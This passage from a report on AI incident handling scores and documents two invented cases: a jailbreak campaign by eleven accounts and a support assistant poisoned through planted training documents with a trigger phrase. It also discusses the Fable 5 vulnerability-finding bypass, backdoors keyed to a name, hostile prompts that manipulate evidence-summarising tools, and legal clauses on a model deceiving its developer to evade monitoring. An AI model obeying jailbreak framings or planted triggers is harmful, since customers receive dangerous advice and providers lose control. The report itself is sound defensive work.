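| Harm added | 2: customers switch off a security setting | 2: provisional, until an expert has assessed the details |
| Breadth | 0: one phrase and one piece of advice | 1: one subject so far |
| Ease of repetition | 1: customers seldom use the phrase | 2: anyone can copy the prompt, but the model usually refuses |
| Dependent systems | 1: one support page | 1: some customers' products use the model |
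| Irreversibility | 1: staff can replace the model and warn customers | 3: nobody can take back the answers |
| Score | 6: this week | 14: today |

The jailbreak now comes first, whereas it came last on NIST's two impact scales. But this order depends heavily on the value for harm added. If the expert finds that the two answers contain nothing beyond a standard textbook, harm added falls to 0 and so does the score. If harm added is 1, the score is 7, and if it is 3, the score is 21, so this value alone can move the case from the standard response to immediate action.

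In the dataset case, the most uncertain factor is the number of dependent systems. If the software company had licensed its model to 300 accounting firms, that factor would rise to 3 and the score to 10, so the work would have to start today.

Those numbers understate the change. Three bad answers in seven weeks is about one every sixteen days, so waiting a day does little harm. If each of the 300 firms had the same traffic, customers would receive about 18 bad answers a day. The scale records this 300-fold increase as a rise of only two points, so a handler who can estimate the harm from a day's delay should also use that estimate.

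A quick way to limit the damage can also change the order of work. An engineer at the software company could probably write a filter for the bad advice in an hour, so it makes sense to do that today, even though the retraining can wait until later in the week.

### Whether the ratings are guesswork

A rating such as a 2 for harm is partly a matter of opinion, and multiplying ratings produces a score that can look more exact than it is. An incident that scores 14 is not necessarily twice as urgent as one that scores 7, and another rater could reasonably choose different values.

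Guesswork doesn't disqualify a severity rating, since much of conventional security practice relies on it too. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found inconsistent ratings even for common types of vulnerability. When 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again, 68% gave different severity ratings than before.

Jailbreak ratings may be even less consistent, because raters have no agreed vocabulary. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, warns that overlapping categories of jailbreak make classification hard to reproduce. Two analysts who disagree about which technique was used will probably also disagree about its breadth. Anthropic's draft includes worked examples, which should help, but it includes no test of whether independent raters agree.

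Some of the inputs can be measured, however. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost above $14,200.

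Those figures are much better than an analyst's impression of how easy a model is to jailbreak. But they reflect only the publicly documented techniques that FAR.AI combined, so an attacker with a new technique might succeed where FAR.AI's search failed. The cost of a jailbreak also does not show how much harm the answers could do.

Where a rater is unsure, it is sensible to record a range and then work on the input that could change the decision. In the jailbreak case, raising ease of repetition from 2 to 3 moves the score only from 14 to 16, so a week spent measuring the success rate would not change the priority. An expert could assess the two answers in an afternoon, and the result could move the case into any of the four bands. The provider should treat the incident as grave until that assessment is done, but should not keep it at that level for weeks because nobody has read the answers.

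A provider still needs that expert even if it uses more elaborate mathematics. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed scoring method for AI risks, includes Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates a score many times with inputs drawn from a range. This can show how uncertain the score is, but not whether a chemical procedure works.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day, it released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners only. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

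A reported safeguard failure prompted the order. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended the model to comply with the legal order, not because its own staff had rated the bypass as severe. The government therefore made the priority decision. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* adds that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so the public account of the government's reasons comes mainly from Anthropic.

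There is a good case for a low rating. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Capability gain would therefore be zero, making the bypass CJS-0. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine also considered the bypass minor and the government's response outsized, though it admitted knowing little about the specifics.

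Some caution about the scale is reasonable, because Anthropic proposed it after the suspension, and the bypass that had cut Anthropic off from its customers scores zero on its first question. The comparison with other models is still relevant, but it would be more convincing if an outside party had published it.

The government also had less information on 12 June than Anthropic had at the end of the month. A technique that reveals simple flaws might also reveal difficult ones, and Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5. Until somebody tested the technique, harm added could plausibly have been anywhere from 0 to 3. That uncertainty justified urgent testing, but much less clearly justified withdrawing the model from everyone.

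On NIST's scale, the bypass had no functional impact, but the order's was High because customers could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. Anthropic's fix, a new classifier, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. A team that rates only the attack will miss disruption caused by the response, which can be greater than the harm the team is trying to prevent.

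Anthropic now proposes to start preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Under that rule, Anthropic would probably have waited for a routine classifier update to address the technique Amazon reported.

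## Documenting and reporting the incident

By now each organisation's log contains test results, ratings and decisions as well as the first observations. Other people will depend on it, including the engineer who retrains the assistant, the expert who reads the jailbroken answers and the lawyer who decides whether to notify a regulator, and most of them were not there when the incident began.

### The record in SP 800-61

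Cichonski and colleagues suggest keeping each incident in an issue tracker, a database of the kind support teams use for open problems. Each entry should include the incident's status, a summary, its indicators, related incidents, every handler's actions, the chain of custody, impact assessments, contact details, a list of evidence, handlers' comments and the next steps.

The chain of custody is a signed record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence. It matters mainly if a case reaches court. For each item, handlers record identifying information, who handled it, the time and time zone when they did, and where they stored it. Unlike a seized laptop, a file of model weights has no serial number, so handlers should identify it by its hash.

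Opinions and conclusions belong in the incident report, not the log, but they can be hard to separate from facts when the evidence is text. It is a fact that the classifier scored a prompt 0.91, but calling the prompt malicious is a conclusion. Even "jailbreak" is a conclusion, because it assumes that the provider meant to prevent the output. The provider's analyst should log that eleven accounts sent prompts with a shared passage, and record separately that one group probably controls them, so that the log remains accurate if that guess is wrong.

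Cichonski and colleagues also recommend that handlers work in pairs where possible, so that one can take notes while the other does the technical work. This would suit the software company, because an engineer who tries 40 shortened versions of a question in an afternoon is unlikely to remember which ones failed.

### What an AI incident adds

CoSAI lists the fields that an AI system should log for each interaction. The right-hand column of the table below gives the likely consequence of losing each field.

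| CoSAI's field | What investigators cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | The order of events across the model, the classifier and the account records |
| Identity | Which prompts came from the same account |
| Prompt text | The input that produced the answer, including any trigger phrase |
| Completion text | What the user received |
| Model name and version | Which weights produced the answer |
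| Retrieved documents | Whether bad advice came from the weights or from a document the model looked up |
| Tool calls | Whether the answer led to an action, such as sending a file |
| Trace or session ID | Which messages belong to one conversation |
| Token usage and latency | Whether the traffic pattern suggested automated use, if the text is gone |
| Confidence score and drift metrics | How the output looked to monitoring tools at the time |

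The prompt and the completion are the hardest to replace. If the software company had stored only its assistant's answers, it would know the assistant gave bad advice but could not find the phrase that caused it. If the model provider had stored only prompts, it could resend them, but the answers would differ from the ones the account holders received. The last two rows of the table are more useful for detecting an incident than for reconstructing it.

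Timestamps help only if the systems' clocks agree. A classifier whose clock is three minutes behind could appear to have flagged an answer before the model wrote it.

CoSAI's table omits several things an investigator would need in both invented cases, though the framework mentions most of them elsewhere. For example, its forensics advice calls for the system prompt and any other parameters used with the model.

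| Additional record | What investigators cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Whether changed instructions, rather than training data, caused the answer |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Whether a later test ran under the same conditions |
| Safeguard version and threshold | Whether the classifier in use that day should have caught the prompt |
| Dataset version and hashes | Which documents the model learned from |
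| Copy of the weights | How the suspect model behaved, once staff have replaced it |

Safeguard versions are easy to forget because safeguards can change while the model stays the same. If the provider's flags for one kind of request rise from 20 a week to 60, the cause could be a new campaign or an engineer lowering the threshold. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists changes to guardrails (safeguards) among the events to log, along with the system prompt version and where each output was used.

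Staff can edit a file without renaming it, so a dataset's name is not enough to identify it. The software company should keep a manifest, which lists the hash of every document, and record a hash of the manifest itself. With a common 32-byte hash, the hashes for 100,000 documents take up about 3 megabytes. If the company has also kept the documents, it can then show exactly which ones went into training.

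Handlers should make these copies before they change anything. In the dataset case, even the one-hour filter for bad advice would alter what the assistant does. For a model that looks up documents, CoSAI also recommends preserving the database it searches.

Conversation logs are difficult to keep because of what they contain. Storage space is seldom a good reason to keep less. If a provider handles 10 million conversations a day at 10 kilobytes each, 90 days of text comes to 9 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

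### Two sample records

The following record shows the dataset case on its second day. The dates, names and version numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | In progress. Declared 3 November 2026, 14:10 UTC |
| Summary | Support assistant advises customers to switch off a security setting when a question contains a certain phrase |
| Indicators | Customer's screenshot, 2 November, 10:15 UTC. Two earlier complaints about the same advice |
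| System | Assistant 1.3, system prompt 12, temperature 0.7. No document search or tools |
| Tests | Customer's exact text: bad advice in 27 of 30 tries. Original model, same settings: 0 of 30 |
| Evidence | Three stored conversations, weights, training documents, manifest and web-form records. Hashes in evidence log |
| Custody | R. Osei copied weights and documents to restricted storage, 3 November, 14:35 UTC |
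| Actions | M. Lind switched on output filter, 3 November, 16:20 UTC |
| Impact | Three customers known. No reported break-ins. Priority: this week |
| Next steps | Retrain without the 250 documents, search other datasets, warn customers |
| Assessment | Tampering likely. Sincere bad advice not yet ruled out |

The model provider's record needs less about training and more about accounts and safeguards.

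| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | In progress. Declared 9 November 2026, 09:30 UTC |
| Summary | Eleven accounts sent prompts with a shared framing, seeking one kind of prohibited output |
| Indicators | 44 classifier flags, 30 October to 8 November |
| System | Model snapshot 2026-10, classifier 7, threshold 0.80. System prompt and temperature stored with each request |
| Results | 38 refusals and 6 answers. Two answers contain details the provider meant to withhold |
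| Evidence | 44 full exchanges in restricted store, reference J-118. Account and payment records |
| Custody | A. Moreau exported exchanges, 9 November, 09:50 UTC. Two named experts have access |
| Actions | Checked accounts against list of authorised testers: no match. Suspended all eleven |
| Impact | No known use of the answers. Priority: today, provisional |
| Next steps | Expert assessment of two answers, search for earlier uses of the framing, tests on other models |
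| Assessment | One group possible. Copying from a public forum also possible |

Both records keep the assessment in its own row. The second record has a reference number in place of the prompt and answer, so a manager can read it without reading the jailbreak.

### Personal data in the logs

People tell chatbots about their health, finances and colleagues, and a log of full prompts contains all of it. The software company's customers may paste in invoices with names and bank details. If someone stole the log, the privacy breach would be worse than the one caused by either of the attacks it documents.

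When full prompts are too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping either a hash of each prompt, along with the time, user and model, or the text with personal details and secrets masked.

Hashing would help little in either case. A hash can confirm that two prompts are identical, but it would not link eleven accounts that had reworded the same framing. It would also hide the trigger phrase from the software company. Hashing also protects short texts poorly, because anyone who can guess a message can hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

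Masking is better because it leaves most of the wording intact, but software that masks names could remove a trigger. Some of the backdoors that Hughes and colleagues built responded to the name "Joe Biden", which a privacy filter might well replace with a blank. The software company's log would then contain the bad answers without the words in the questions that triggered them.

A sensible arrangement is to keep the full text for a short period under tight access and the masked text for longer. The short period has to be long enough for users to report problems. The customer in the dataset case sent his screenshot seven weeks after launch. Deleting full prompts after 30 days could have lost the earliest bad answers, whereas keeping them for 90 days would have covered them all.

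### Deletion and evidence

Keeping evidence for an investigation can conflict with an organisation's limits on data retention. Cichonski and colleagues give the example of an organisation that keeps emails for only 180 days but has thousands of them on a disk image saved for an investigation. They advise against keeping the image beyond the limit unless it is absolutely necessary. But they note that most organisations retain evidence for months or years, and that a prosecution may require keeping it longer.

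Customers may also have a legal right to have their data deleted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants this right, with an exception for data an organisation needs for legal claims. That exception could cover the web-form records behind the 250 documents, but it would be much harder to apply to every support conversation kept in case it proves useful. The attacker could also request deletion, and a support agent who granted the request without checking for open incidents would erase the evidence of who submitted the documents.

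Repairs can also destroy evidence. Once the software company has removed the planted documents, retrained the assistant and deleted the old weights, nobody can test a new theory about the cause. The company therefore needs to archive the poisoned files, but outside any folder from which it collects training data, or the next assistant may learn from them again. CoSAI recommends adding material from incidents to later safety training, which is a good idea as long as an engineer selects and labels each example.

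For zero-retention customers, the provider has no text to preserve, but it can record the model version and classifier score of each flagged exchange alongside the account details and times it keeps. A contract that let it keep the flagged exchanges themselves for a limited time would be more useful, but would give the customer somewhat less privacy.

### Records that are dangerous to read

The jailbreak record points to a working jailbreak and two answers that may help someone do harm. Conventional teams have a similar problem with exploit code, and Cichonski and colleagues recommend encrypting incident documents and letting only authorised staff read them. But an exploit for one server loses most of its value as people install the patch, while a jailbreak may keep working on other companies' models. If an answer contains a sound chemical procedure, no software update will make it harmless.

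The full exchanges should be in a separate store that records every access. The ordinary incident record should hold only a reference, a hash and a general description, which is enough for most people, including the executive who approves the account suspensions. An engineer improving the classifier also needs the prompts, and the subject expert needs the answers.

Staff should also be careful when using AI tools to summarise evidence, because a hostile prompt in the evidence might manipulate the tool. CoSAI warns that attackers can target such tools and suggests running them in an isolated environment. If the tool belongs to an outside company, pasting in the prompt also sends the jailbreak to that company.

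### Versions for sharing

An organisation that does not share its incident reports leaves others open to the same attack, so it needs redacted versions that it can share. CoSAI advises removing personal data from the reports and disclosing weaknesses responsibly to the model's provider. It also observes that the work of anonymising data discourages organisations from sharing. Redacted versions are easier to prepare while the incident is open than a year later.

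| Reader | Jailbreak case | Dataset case |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned handlers | Full exchanges and account records | Full conversations, documents, weights and web-form records |
| Other developers | The framing, affected models and signs to search for, without the answers | The phrase, the bad advice and the planted documents, without customers' details |
| Public | General type of technique, dates, known harm and the repair | What the assistant advised, when, and what customers should do |

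Another provider needs the framing to test its own model, but not the two worrying answers, because it can see whether that model refuses. The Traffic Light Protocol, one of the marking schemes available in CoSAI's playbook format, uses colour labels to show how widely recipients may share a document. The label is only an instruction, so the sender still has to trust the recipient.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has a good rule for marking redactions. When a developer redacts one of the safety documents the law requires it to publish, it must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not apply this rule to incident logs, but an organisation could adopt it for them so that readers know whether the missing text is, for example, a customer's name or the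 name of a chemical.

### Shared reporting formats

Organisations can learn from each other's incidents more easily if they describe them in the same way. Several formats exist for different purposes.

An analyst can cite the relevant technique from MITRE's ATLAS in the incident record, which helps others find similar attacks. ATLAS has entries for both cases, poisoning training data and jailbreaking a language model, but it has no natural place for the software company's temperature setting or the provider's classifier threshold.

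The AI Incident Database collects publicly reported harms and lists the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. The dataset case would fit once it became public, because three customers received bad advice. The jailbreak case fits less well because, although the attackers got what they wanted, nobody can yet name a victim.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, proposed a reporting format for governments in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). The format concentrates on consequences, such as the type and severity of harm, who suffered it and in which industry. This would help a regulator compare a poisoned support assistant with a faulty medical device, but would not help an engineer reproduce either fault.

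*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) proposes a standard report for flaws that outsiders find in AI systems. A reporter identifies the system and version, describes the flaw so that others can reproduce it, and explains which policy it violates. The flaw need not have caused harm. This format is the best one for reporting the framing in the jailbreak case, although it describes a weakness in one model better than a campaign by eleven accounts. It could also cover the customer's screenshot, but an outsider could not fill in the dataset hashes.

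CoSAI points to STIX 2.1, a machine-readable format for threat information, for exchanging technical traces automatically. The format handles network addresses and file hashes well, so the provider could use it to share the addresses the accounts connected from, and the software company could use it to share hashes of the planted files. A trigger phrase or a jailbreak framing would need a custom field, which the receiving organisation would have to know how to read.

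A company still needs a complete internal record, because these public formats don't request enough information for it to repeat its own tests. It can use that record to fill in any of them later.

### Legal duties to report

California and New York have passed similar laws for developers of the largest models. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and require the developer to report a "critical safety incident". California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final amendments to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

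The two states define a critical safety incident in the same words. Any of four events qualifies:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

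A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form does not count.

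The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower threshold. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no deadline in days for these providers, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) does.

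| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Both states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
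| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

New York's deadline makes the log's timestamps legally important. The 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, even if no one has formally decided that it has. An entry recording what an analyst learned on Monday afternoon could show that a report on Friday was late.

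The state reports are short. Both laws require the incident's date, why it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. California's law exempts these reports from the state's public records act, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York has a similar exemption, so a developer need not leave out important facts for fear that a journalist will request them. Reports should still not contain a working jailbreak, because both states may pass them to other government bodies.

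### Whether the two cases qualify

The software company would not have to report the dataset case to either state, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model once on 100,000 documents of 500 tokens each needs about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or about one 40-millionth of the threshold.

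The result would probably be the same if a frontier developer had trained the assistant, since nobody was hurt. If the bad advice had concerned drug doses and a patient had died, the developer would have to decide whether poisoning is an "unauthorized modification" of the weights. The developer's own training software changed the weights, but it was trained on documents that the attacker had planted without authorisation. The definition is unclear on this point, so a cautious developer would report the incident.

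The model provider may well be a frontier developer, but the jailbreak case does not qualify either. Two answers with worrying details do not count as harm, and no one has stolen or changed the weights. Users did deceive the model, but the clause on deception covers only a model that deceives its developer. Even the GTG-1002 espionage campaign would probably not qualify, because people made its main decisions and Anthropic reported neither injuries nor damage on that scale.

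The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose the provider's expert concludes that the two answers would work, and a message from one account suggests that its owner plans to use them. The provider should call the police, even though on a literal reading neither state law would require it to tell anyone until the harm had occurred.

Under the EU rules, one death that the answers indirectly caused could be enough, but no such harm has occurred. The software company is not the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Act also has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, but an accounting support page would not normally count as one.

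High reporting thresholds are reasonable for the same reason that a provider does not open a case for every jailbreak. But they also mean regulators will hear little about near misses, which could show how a serious incident might happen. California encourages, but does not require, developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the computing threshold. This covers more models but still leaves out less serious events. A quarterly summary of severe jailbreaks, without the prompts, would tell regulators more about near misses and take little work.

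Older laws are more likely to apply than any of these. CoSAI points out that all 50 US states have breach notification laws and that the GDPR covers personal data breaches, so either model attack could have required a notice if it had exposed personal data, but neither did. Of the three incidents, the Saturday-night password theft is the most likely to require a notice, because the intruder opened a server that held payroll files. In the dataset case, if a customer switched off the security setting and an intruder then got into its accounts, the customer might have to report the breach and would need the software company's records to explain how it happened.
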